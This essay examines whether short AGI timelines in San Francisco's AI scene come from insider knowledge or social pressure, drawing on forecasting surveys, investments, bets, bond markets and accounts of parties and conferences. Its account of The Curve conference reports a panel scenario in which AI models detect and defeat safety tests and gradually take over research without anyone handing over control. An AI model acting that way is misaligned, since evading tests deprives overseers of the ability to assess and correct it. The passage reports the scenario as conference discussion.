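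There are good reasons to be cautious about the result. Murphy and colleagues warn that comparisons between small groups have less power to detect differences. If a randomly chosen industry employee gave a higher forecast than a randomly chosen economist 63 times in 100, a rough calculation suggests that a standard test with about 75 people in each group would detect the difference about four times in five. Experts and the general public differed by about this much on driverless cars, with the median expert expecting 20% of American ride-hailing trips to be driverless by 2030 and the public expecting 12%. The test would often miss a smaller difference, so two professions could differ by almost this much without LEAP reliably detecting it.

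The industry group is also a poor stand-in for San Francisco's insiders. Only 20 of its 76 members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The rest included staff of smaller AI companies and people the organisers had first found through academic papers. The policy group included people from Epoch AI, GovAI and the Future of Life Institute, who often belong to the same social circles as the AI companies' safety staff. If both groups included insiders, comparing them would tend to show no difference.

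Staff of the top AI labs, whose views matter most here, made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who responded. For its headline figures, the team weighted lab staff's answers more heavily, raising their share to 16%, but weighting cannot recover the opinions of people who declined. The group comparisons did not use these weights. Nobody knows whether lab staff with the shortest timelines were less likely to respond, but they may have been too busy to fill in a monthly survey or uninterested in what the world would look like in 2040.

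Another check tests the social explanation more directly. Effective altruism, a movement focused on finding the most useful ways to do good, has long been one of the main social networks among people worried about AI. People with ties to it, broadly defined, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. The team reduced their weight to 12%, and the overall forecasts barely changed. If the network had led its members to forecast much faster progress than everyone else, cutting their weight by more than half should have made the panel's forecasts slower. A median can hide some of that change, but probably not much.

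The clearest division in the LEAP data is between experts and the public. The public predicted less progress than the experts on 71% of the 68 forecasts and more on 21%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed, they usually expected less progress.

### The "rapid progress" question

In their 2025 paper, Murphy and colleagues also concluded that their experts expected far slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. They based this partly on a question about three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

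The panelists had answered a slightly different question: what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for how things had turned out. A predicted share of a vote is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not give her a 55% chance of winning. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 30% chance that progress will be so rapid that everyone chooses the rapid scenario, and otherwise expects nobody to choose it. She might write 30, the average share she expects, or 0, the most likely share. The institute's reading holds only if panelists gave the average, and no one can tell from the answers how many did.

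Critics raised this on a discussion forum, and the Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post announcing the panel, thanked the institute for correcting both the post and the paper, and credited the blogger titotal with a full account of the error.

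Another complaint was that the scenarios had no option for very little progress. Even the slow one describes AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A co-author replied that panelists only had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Panelists also disagreed about what counts as slow, since some of them, the co-author said, thought the slow scenario had already come true.

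These faults make the 23% figure a less reliable measure of how likely rapid progress is. They matter less for comparisons between professions, since everyone saw the same wording. The 32 in 408 also rests mostly on questions with definite answers, as does much of the case that experts expect less than company leaders do. The median panelist expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030. That is below the 6.8% that recent trends would give, but far from the mass unemployment that Amodei has warned could come within one to five years.

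### Economists and AI experts outside the panel

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared the professions again with a new sample in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study (2026), published under the same title, lists 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for another set of three scenarios for 2030. In the moderate one, AI completes coding tasks that would take a person five days and runs research laboratories with some supervision. In the rapid one, it can also run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

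Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61% chance and AI experts gave them 62%, so economists were barely more sceptical on this measure. The public gave them 59% and superforecasters 55%.

For the rapid scenario alone, the median economist gave 10% and the median AI expert 15%. But when LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, its economists gave 20% and its industry and policy experts 23%. The difference between the two samples of economists is larger than the gap between professions in either sample. Some of that difference may be due to timing, since LEAP's members all answered at the end of a winter of fast progress, and some is probably due to who agreed to join. A five-point gap between insiders and outsiders in a survey may therefore reflect who was recruited.

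Economists and AI experts disagree about what AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues found that experts' views of the economic effects differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. If the rapid scenario comes true, the median economist expects the American economy to be growing by 3.5% a year in 2050, and the median AI expert expects 5.3%. Many of the economists wrote about diffusion, the spread of a technology through workplaces after its invention, and pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity.

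The San Francisco view is that AGI is near and will change the world quickly. Outsiders seem to doubt the quick change more than the nearness of AGI. AI researchers had doubts about it too. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would accelerate explosively within two years of machines surpassing people at every task.

### Whether outsiders are catching up

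If insiders simply know more, outsiders should move towards their view over time. Surveys that question people repeatedly can roughly test whether they do.

The median forecast in the AI Impacts surveys hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, going from 2061 to 2060. A year later, after ChatGPT came out, it was 2047. The later survey covered more conferences and journals, but researchers who had published at the two original conferences held much the same views as the full sample, so a change in who answered does not explain the shift.

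LEAP is a better test because it follows the same individuals. In its first round and again nine months later, panelists estimated how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed. The superforecasters, most of whom do not build AI, moved about twice as far as the experts and roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

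Superforecasters even expected faster progress than experts did on one technical question. The research group METR measures AI by its time horizon, the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. In spring 2026, LEAP's median superforecaster expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public said 2037. AI progress has already outpaced some of LEAP's other forecasts.

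This pattern is consistent with insiders having noticed something early. But a popular mistake would also spread outwards, and a panelist who reads every week that AGI is near may adjust her answers for that reason alone. The superforecasters' record makes this less likely for them, since their reputation depends on not being swayed by popular opinion. In a survey of predictions for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were also only about as accurate as everyone else, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

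### Continents, but no cities

The largest geographical difference in these surveys is that researchers who studied in Asia expect AGI sooner, which does not fit a story about California. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to beat people at every task within about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. By 2023 the gap had shrunk, with researchers with a first degree from Asia giving a date 11 years earlier than everyone else combined, rather than just those who had studied in North America. Neither seniority nor number of citations made a significant difference.

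Where AI researchers went to university is a weak guide to where they live, since many who studied in Beijing or Delhi now work in California. Still, the gap in forecasts between researchers who studied in different places shows that one group can differ from its colleagues by decades without anyone attributing the difference to social life in San Francisco, and no one has explained this gap convincingly.

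None of these surveys measures how far respondents live from San Francisco. LEAP recorded each expert's continent, and 67% of those in the first round lived in North America, a category that would include both an Anthropic engineer and an economist in Toronto. Cerebral Valley took place in San Francisco, but nobody has compared its audience with a similar one elsewhere.

To settle the matter, a survey would need to question people who do the same work in different places. It could include research staff from Google DeepMind's offices in London and California, safety researchers in Berkeley and Oxford, and programmers in San Francisco who have nothing to do with AI companies. Everyone would get the same definition of AGI and be randomly assigned to give either years or probabilities. They would also say whether they use unreleased models at work and how many of their close friends work at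 AI companies. With about 130 people in each group, the survey would usually detect a difference between two groups if a random member of one gave an earlier date than a random member of the other 60% of the time. If DeepMind's two offices agreed with each other but San Francisco's other programmers did not agree with them, the belief in short timelines would be tied to the industry rather than the city.

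That would still leave open whether people learn the belief in San Francisco or bring it with them. To find out, the organisers could survey people when they apply for jobs at AI companies there and again a year later, whether or not they were hired. Both groups took AI seriously enough to apply. If only those who were hired moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier, something about the job or the city probably changed their minds. Comparing those who used unreleased models with those who did not would then help to show whether they were persuaded by evidence or by the people around them.

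## What investments, bets and spending reveal about belief

People lose almost nothing by giving a survey answer that turns out to be badly wrong, but they can lose a great deal by acting on a belief. An engineer who says that AGI is two years away and spends her pension on travelling the world probably believes it.

Costly choices can still be misleading evidence of what people believe. A fund manager who bets clients' money takes a share of the gains but doesn't repay the losses, and a billionaire can lose a million dollars without noticing. Many choices also make sense under several different beliefs. Someone who buys shares in a chip maker may expect AGI by 2028, strong chip sales next year, or just a buyer who will pay more next month. Investors may even put huge sums into projects they expect to fail. If a $10 billion data centre has a 15% chance of earning $100 billion and otherwise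 earns nothing, it earns $15 billion on average, so a company could reasonably build it while thinking it would probably lose the full $10 billion.

### Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments in an amended filing for its stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments for computing power. Third-quarter revenue was just under $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year, so the disclosed commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that pace.

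How much revenue Anthropic would need to meet these commitments depends on how soon the payments fall due. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments come to about $90 billion a year. If they took up 60% of revenue, leaving the rest for salaries, other costs and profit, Anthropic would need revenue of about $149 billion a year, a little over twice its current pace. If the payments were spread over five years at the same share of revenue, it would need about $298 billion a year, more than four times its current pace.

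Neither figure requires AGI. Apple takes in around $400 billion a year, mostly by selling phones, and American employers pay more than $10 trillion a year in wages, so AI that made office workers moderately more productive could plausibly earn $298 billion. Anthropic's recent growth also makes the commitments look less reckless. Fortune reported that the company's revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year and about 47% in the latest quarter. Four more quarters at that rate would more than quadruple it. Companies also have a competitive motive to commit early, because data centres take years to build and a company that waits may lose its customers to a rival.

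The commitments do show that Anthropic's managers expect demand to keep growing fast, since signing them would be ruinous if sales levelled off now. Wachter and Wachter (2026), as described in the July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, argue that the big technology companies' investment, combined with industry forecasts, implies high expected growth for the whole economy, though with great uncertainty. But Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, said on a Mercatus Center podcast in March 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, that AI companies could make a lot of money in a boom like that of the late 1990s without transforming the economy in the next five years.

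### Aschenbrenner's hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner named his hedge fund after his essays, Situational Awareness. The essays predicted a race to build ever larger computing clusters, so an investor who believed them would want to own AI companies and the businesses that supply their chips and electricity. The fund did very well from bets on AI until July 2026, when it nearly collapsed.

The fund had been investing with borrowed money. If someone with $100 borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares, a 20% fall in the share price loses her $60, or 60% of her own money. Her lenders may then demand more cash, known as a margin call, and force her to sell while prices are low. Margin calls in July made the fund sell a large part of its publicly traded shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026). The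 fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. Those figures imply that $100 invested in January had grown to roughly $539 by the end of June, then fallen to $188.50 by the end of September.

Aschenbrenner told investors that he would now accept "volatility" but never "existential risk", even if the fund's view proved totally wrong. After Anthropic's listing, about 70% of the portfolio was in public companies and 30% in private ones. The fund's current size is hard to judge from outside. Its reported holdings fell by 92% in one quarter, but Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, warned that this might not be a retreat. Its filings cover American-traded shares and options on a single day and leave out cash, private companies and short positions (sales of borrowed shares, which pay off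 if the price falls). Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026) describes a substantial new portfolio of AI shares and options. By November Aschenbrenner was considering borrowing again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026).

All this is good evidence that he believes AI will keep growing in importance, though he has been betting other people's money. It is much weaker evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2027. Chip and power companies profit when their customers build data centres, even if the models inside never match people at most mental work. The fund's losses are equally uninformative about AGI's arrival. It lost almost two-thirds of its value in the same summer that Sam Altman said the singularity had begun and Dario Amodei saw AI progress speed up drastically.

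People who doubt short timelines can also bet on the AI industry. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not the AI critic Gary Marcus) agree that progress will be more gradual than forecasts of AGI by 2027 suggest. One put the chance of a crash by the end of 2026 at about 25% and the other at 4%. Their signs of a crash included annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, which now earns that in about two days.

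### Public bets on timelines

A bet can name an event and a deadline, which makes it easier to interpret than a share purchase.

The best-known bet is between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. Some are things ordinary adults do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. Others are expert work, such as writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Three require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, so he needs at least one of those last three.

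If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he is at least 91% confident of winning, which is a strong statement from a recent insider. However, both men promised to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities, and Brundage is mostly risking his reputation. The bet is still open. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows that 54 forecasters on the prediction site gave Marcus an 83% chance in early 2025, but that was before nearly two years of further progress.

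Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made a bet with Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, after ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm. Under the terms in *AI Bet!*, Barnett paid Caplan $500 in January 2023 and wins if an AI earns an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Three months after the payment, GPT-4 took the original exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A and what would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he had expected a C that year and a B in three years. He did not concede, since he still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. He later reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had also got an A on a new exam.

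Barnett has also lost money by underestimating AI progress. He and Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, bet at even odds that no more than one of several milestones would be reached before 2026. The prediction market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists some of them, including scores above 80% on every part of a broad knowledge test and above 90% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Both men paid before the deadline. One of them later said that his timelines had been too long and that he had not noticed existing trends already pointed to a loss.

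In both cases people underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, which counts in the insiders' favour. But a machine can pass an economics exam long before it can replace an economist. A newer bet by the writer Freddie deBoer is about the economy. He wins only if every condition on a list holds until February 2029, including that no occupational category in the official statistics loses half its jobs. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gave him about a 60% chance but pointed out that he could lose if one tiny category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000.

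Refusing a bet may reveal very little. In 2022 Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk over his AGI forecast in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that he then offered another bet, which an investor raised to $10 million. Musk did not publicly accept either offer. Accepting would not have shown much confidence either, because $10 million is so little to him.

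Bets on human extinction need a different design, because nobody can collect after the world ends. Caplan solves this by paying first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he gives Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn repays $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 2030. In effect, Colburn is taking an expensive loan, which is reasonable if he thinks he may never have to repay it.

### What long-term interest rates imply

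If many investors thought as Colburn does, interest rates would be high. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish developed this into an argument about AI timelines. People who expect AI to make them far richer have less reason to save, because they will need the money less later. People who expect AI to kill them also have less reason to save. When people save less, there is less money to lend, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise.

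The standard formula for the real interest rate, *r*, is *r* = *ρ* + *σg*, where *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, including their risk of dying, *σ* is how strongly they prefer steady spending over time, and *g* is the growth rate of the economy. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, a common benchmark for an economy transformed by AI, gives 31%. In the inflation-linked bond data that Chow and colleagues used, real rates had never exceeded 5%, and the American 30-year rate ended 2022 at 1.6%.

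They concluded that either investors were right to reject very short timelines or the market was badly mistaken. In the second case, anyone who recognized the mistake could profit by borrowing cheaply or betting on rising rates, and they estimated that at least $1 trillion could be made in American government bonds alone. They also offered some evidence for the mechanism. In four rich countries, higher real rates had tended to precede faster growth, and in Malawi people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

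Bond prices are a better guide to investors' AI timelines than share prices, because extinction would make shares worthless while explosive growth might raise or lower their value. By March 2026 the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years. Halperin thought central banks' fight against inflation probably explained the rise, and that rates were still far below what they would be if investors shared San Francisco's timelines.

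Low real interest rates are strong evidence that investors do not think explosive growth is likely soon, but weak evidence that they dismiss the possibility. With the same settings, a 10% chance that 30% growth starts immediately and lasts a decade would raise the ten-year real rate only from about 3% to about 4%, because people save mainly for futures in which they are not rich. A 10% risk of extinction over the decade would have about the same effect. A 50% chance of explosive growth would raise the rate to about 9.5%.

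Interest rates also depend on how fast the economy will grow, which is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% in 2050 even if AI progress was rapid. By the formula, growth of 3.5% instead of 2% would raise the real rate by 1.5 percentage points. A bond trader who was certain of AGI by 2030 but agreed with those economists about its effects could therefore see little wrong with today's rates.

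Some economists doubt that even explosive growth would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If it brings new kinds of goods, for instance, people may still want to save for them. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presents a model in which expecting transformative AI raises rates substantially. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), he built another model a year later in which rates fall to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. In the second model, the gains go mostly to people who own risky assets, so those who rely on safe bonds may have good reason to keep saving.

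### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi tested how investors respond to news about AI. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, yields on long-term US government bonds (the returns buyers receive) fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

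To see whether this was luck, they repeated the analysis on 5,000 sets of random dates. In windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a change as large as the real one would appear by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. In 30-day windows it would appear about 13% of the time, too often to rule out luck. They then split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their median date for AGI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier, but not around the other 13.

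Investors therefore seem to react to progress towards AGI, but in the opposite direction to the one Chow and colleagues predicted. Taken literally, a simple model implies that each release lowered the growth investors expect by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or else made them think both catastrophe and limitless abundance less likely. Over 30 releases, expected growth would fall by about 1.5 points, which Andrews and Farboodi find surprisingly large. They consider other explanations, such as wealthy shareholders putting their AI gains into safe bonds. Hanno Lustig, with Kung and Paron, suggests in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that faster growth would raise tax revenue much more than spending and so make government debt safer. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against this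 explanation.

Thirty dates is a small sample, and sixteen of them fall in 2025, so their windows overlap. Removing two or three dates can make the result statistically insignificant, although yields still fall. The result depends even more on which models are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 releases, including 23 of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around closed releases, rose by about as much around open ones, and hardly changed when he combined the two. Since the underlying technology is similar, bond investors may care less about how soon AGI arrives than about who will profit from it.

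## Daily life and social pressure in San Francisco's AI scene

People in San Francisco's AI scene often work, live and go to parties with others who expect AGI soon, whereas a bond trader in New York can form a view of AI without meeting anyone who builds it. If the scene shapes what people in it believe, it probably does so in offices, shared houses and conference halls, all of which journalists and residents have described first-hand.

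### "Feel the AGI"

The scene's best-known slogan, "feel the AGI", came from Ilya Sutskever when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that he repeated it constantly and had led employees in chanting it at a holiday party. He had also commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, and set it on fire to symbolise OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles. Willison noted at the time, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, that the article drew on Hao's research for a book.

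Sutskever was asking staff to take seriously something that many of them already said they believed. A person can agree that AGI may arrive within five years and still choose a pension as though it won't. Feeling the AGI meant letting the forecast change how one worked and what one worried about. Sutskever's worries included physical danger, because he expected governments to want the technology badly enough to put its makers at risk. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025), which reports on Hao's book *Empire of AI*, quotes him telling his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He assured them that going into it would be optional. A researcher who was present told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who thought AGI would bring about "literally a rapture", a view the researcher evidently did not share.

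Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence alongside Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 over the company's approach to safety. Fortune (2024) reported that in his parting message he told employees to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with the gravitas their work deserved. At a party the chant had presumably expressed excitement, but Leike used the same words to urge caution. People could share the slogan despite other disagreements, as long as they believed AGI was coming.

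The slogan soon spread beyond the company. In *agi (disambiguation)*, a 2025 essay about San Francisco, where she lives, Jasmine Sun listed it among the "vague mantras" she kept hearing from believers. That March, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose (2025) predicted in *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready* that at least one company would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. The column's web address, as cited in AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, includes the words "why I'm feeling the AGI". Unlike Roose's prediction, the slogan gives no date, so events can't prove the people who repeat it wrong.

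### Moving to the city and getting hired

One of Sun's friends visited San Francisco to decide whether to leave his finance job for a frontier AI company. On a walk around Alamo Square, he wondered aloud whether AI would be revolutionary or "just a normal technology like the internet or phones". If the people who settle on "revolutionary" are the ones who move, a selection effect explains some of the scene's agreement. But Sun's friend was still undecided while surrounded by people who had already made up their minds, so social influence may also play a part.

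Others join AI companies out of fear. In June 2026 Sun told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, about the "permanent underclass", the idea that once AI does most of the work, people who own no share of it will be poor for good. A friend studying for a doctorate in AI at Berkeley had told her that about half of the students in her year were finishing early to take jobs at AI companies, and had chosen dissertation topics that would help them get hired. Sun's New York Times article about the idea went viral. She later told Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, that she regards it largely as an edgy joke and that most people do not literally believe it. But she has also met many young workers who say the idea pushed them towards an AI company. The salaries would have tempted them anyway, so it is hard to tell how many joined because of the fear alone.

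Money may also affect who stays. The Irish Times' *‘Nobody ate, nobody drank’* (2026) describes soaring wealth, rising rents and widening social divides in the city. People who think the boom is overblown and turn down jobs in it have to pay those rents without an AI salary, so they may be more likely to leave.

Employers have sometimes asked job candidates directly about their belief in AGI. Sutskever asked "do you feel the AGI?" in job interviews, according to Adam Roberts, a researcher who ended up at Google DeepMind. A question like that can discourage sceptics from joining. It also leads the people who do join to state the belief to a future boss, and they may find it awkward to take back.

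Researchers can also put pressure on executives. Sun argues that the AI companies spent their first five years talking mainly to investors and to the small number of researchers they wanted to hire. An executive who cared little about safety might have pretended to care a great deal, because the best researchers did. If she is right, some of chief executives' public statements about the dangers of AI reflect what their recruits already thought, and the recruits would have heard their own opinions repeated by the people running the company.

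### Houses, parties and a picnic

Noah Smith's 2023 Noahpinion post *AI Techies!* describes the young people gathering around the AI industry, a group he estimated at a few thousand at most. Many lived in group houses near Alamo Square and the Lower Haight, in an area that they and their investors had begun to call Cerebral Valley. At a costume party in one house, guests could visit a room called the Church of GPT and talk to a chatbot that played a sarcastic god with a British accent. Another house reportedly tried to admit only AI researchers and founders who had already sold a company, but the plan failed because too few of them were young enough to want housemates.

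Smith found that this crowd shared a fairly standard set of beliefs: AI would supercharge the economy and replace most jobs, a malign AGI was a serious worry, and it was crucial to make AI friendly to people. He thought any of these might be largely true or largely false, but that either way they gave people a sense of purpose and of being special. Residents of the houses also found jobs, investors and co-founders there, and traded technical knowledge that nobody had written down. They could therefore encounter useful information and social pressure on the same evening, and a resident who came away with a shorter timeline might not know which had caused it.

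Socialising in this way continued as the worries grew. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes an October 2026 picnic in the city where people from start-ups, large technology companies, research nonprofits and activist groups discussed how to prevent the collapse of civilisation "over chips and cookies". These groups often oppose one another, but anyone who spends a free afternoon at such a picnic probably thinks the danger is worth discussing.

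### Rumours about unreleased models

Sutskever also inspired a popular rumour in the scene. In November 2023 he helped remove Sam Altman from OpenAI, but Altman returned within days. The investor Marc Andreessen then asked online, "what did Ilya see?", and the question became a common refrain among people interested in AI, according to Fortune. It implied that Sutskever had seen something at work, perhaps a model capable enough to frighten him.

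Hao's book gives a more ordinary explanation. As Hetzner and Ivanova summarise it, Sutskever and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had come to think that Altman cared too much about money and too little about openness. That does not rule out an alarming AI model as another reason. But for months people had treated a boardroom quarrel as a hint about how close AGI was, though nobody outside the company could check.

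Many events in the scene run under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not to say who said it. The rule lets employees speak frankly about their employers, but it also makes claims hard to trace. Someone who hears at two parties that a company has made a breakthrough can't easily tell whether both reports came from the same engineer.

### Status for believers and the price of doubt

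When Sun began investigating, she asked friends to introduce her to the "most AGI-pilled person you know". The term comes from the film *The Matrix*, where a red pill shows the hero the world as it really is, so it flatters the people it describes. Sun concluded that AGI is easier to understand as a faith and a sign of group membership, which she called a shibboleth, than as a technical milestone.

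By September 2025, Sun's *are you high-agency or an NPC?* was describing a newer vocabulary. An NPC, or non-player character, is a video game figure who follows a script, and people don't want to be called one. In early 2026, the essay *Child's Play* reported that technology companies commonly asked job candidates whether they were "mimetic" (copied others) or "agentic" (acted on their own). Everyone knows that the right answer is "agentic", so giving it doesn't show that a candidate thinks independently.

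People can gain this kind of status without predicting the earliest date. Sun uses "vice signalling" to describe the fashion for start-ups that boast about doing something alarming. One of her examples is Mechanize, which says it wants to automate all human labour. Its founders expected in 2025 that replacing remote workers would take about twenty years, but they seem to have gained more credit for their boldness than they lost for their long timelines.

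Doubters' losses are harder to document. Sun has described "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and investors and start-up founders use it for people who want to slow AI down. But those people can be worried about AI because they think AGI is very near. She adds that the label is less damaging inside the AI companies, where many people share such fears. In a comment on her 2025 essay, a reader who doubted AGI complained that sceptics were badly underrepresented in the debate. That might be because sceptics keep quiet, or because few of them moved to San Francisco. The clearest cost is financial, since someone who turns down a job at an AI company because of their doubts also gives up its shares.

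Outside the city, people often face pressure to be skeptical of short timelines. Sun says that her editors almost always ask whether claims about AI's abilities are "just marketing", and that believing in extinction risk lowers a person's standing among journalists and in Washington's policy circles. A reporter in New York may hide a belief in short timelines for the same reason that an engineer in San Francisco hides doubts about them. If social pressure is a reason to discount the engineer's opinion, it is also a reason to discount the reporter's.

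### The Curve, October 2026

The Curve is an annual conference in Berkeley that brings together a few hundred AI researchers, company executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists. Eli Pariser, best known for *The Filter Bubble*, a book about how personalised websites can cut people off from other points of view, attended in October 2026. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, he describes the mood as warm and chatty on the surface, with "fear and dread bordering on panic" underneath (Pariser, 2026). One influential employee of an AI company compared the moment to December 2019, when a strange illness was spreading elsewhere and few people knew what to make of it.

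A panel on recursive self-improvement opened with a scenario for 2027. Early in the year, AI agents write most of the code while people design the experiments. By the middle of the year, the agents run most of the experiments and people read summaries. By the end, the agents set the research agenda and do a growing share of the safety work, while tests of the models become unreliable because the models detect them. Nobody in the scenario ever decides to hand over control. Most of the people Pariser talked to seemed to accept this timeline, and thought the self-improvement cycle would begin in earnest in three to six months unless something changed. Another panel assumed that clearly superhuman AI would be in use by the third quarter of 2027.

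The first stage of that scenario had largely happened already, since Anthropic had said in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. The later stages are much bolder predictions. Pariser was also reporting conversations, in which people may accept a panel's scenario for the sake of discussion. When the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security polled a similar crowd eight months earlier, the median forecast for when AI would be able to do nearly all jobs was 2033. That is a later milestone than automated AI research, so both results could be accurate. But the same person might also answer differently in an anonymous poll than in a corridor conversation.

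The most cautious timeline in Pariser's account came from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security. She tried to define a "minimum viable superintelligence". It would work with text, images and sound, operate alone for long periods, keep learning, and far surpass people at many tasks, though perhaps not at braiding a child's hair. She did not think it required any extraordinary breakthrough, and she expected it "soon", meaning maybe five to ten years. Pariser noted that many others there expected it sooner.

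"Long timelines aren't what they used to be," Toner said. Her range of five to ten years from the conference, or 2031 to 2036, would sound startlingly early to a gathering of economists, but at The Curve it was one of the longer estimates. A newcomer who wanted to seem moderate there could have picked eight years and felt like a sceptic. The remark could also mean that, without social pressure, people who used to expect AGI in thirty years had changed their minds after watching two years of rapid progress.

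Some of what Pariser heard came from direct knowledge. A friend at a major AI company had listened to a rival's plan for keeping AI under control and told Pariser, with some disappointment, that it was basically the same as their own company's. The friend said that every company had a plan for the next 14 months and that nobody had a reasonable one after that. An outsider could not have compared the plans, but the idea that AI would outgrow them in 14 months was still a forecast.

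### Tribes, critics and people who changed their minds

Sun sees the scene as "a bunch of little tribes", including effective altruists, "progress studies" enthusiasts, who look for ways to speed up technological and economic growth, and effective accelerationists, who want AI to go faster. They constantly argue about whether to slow AI down. A small minority told her that they did not much mind whether people or machines ended up in charge. Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, took this as a sign of how hard it would be to agree on safety.

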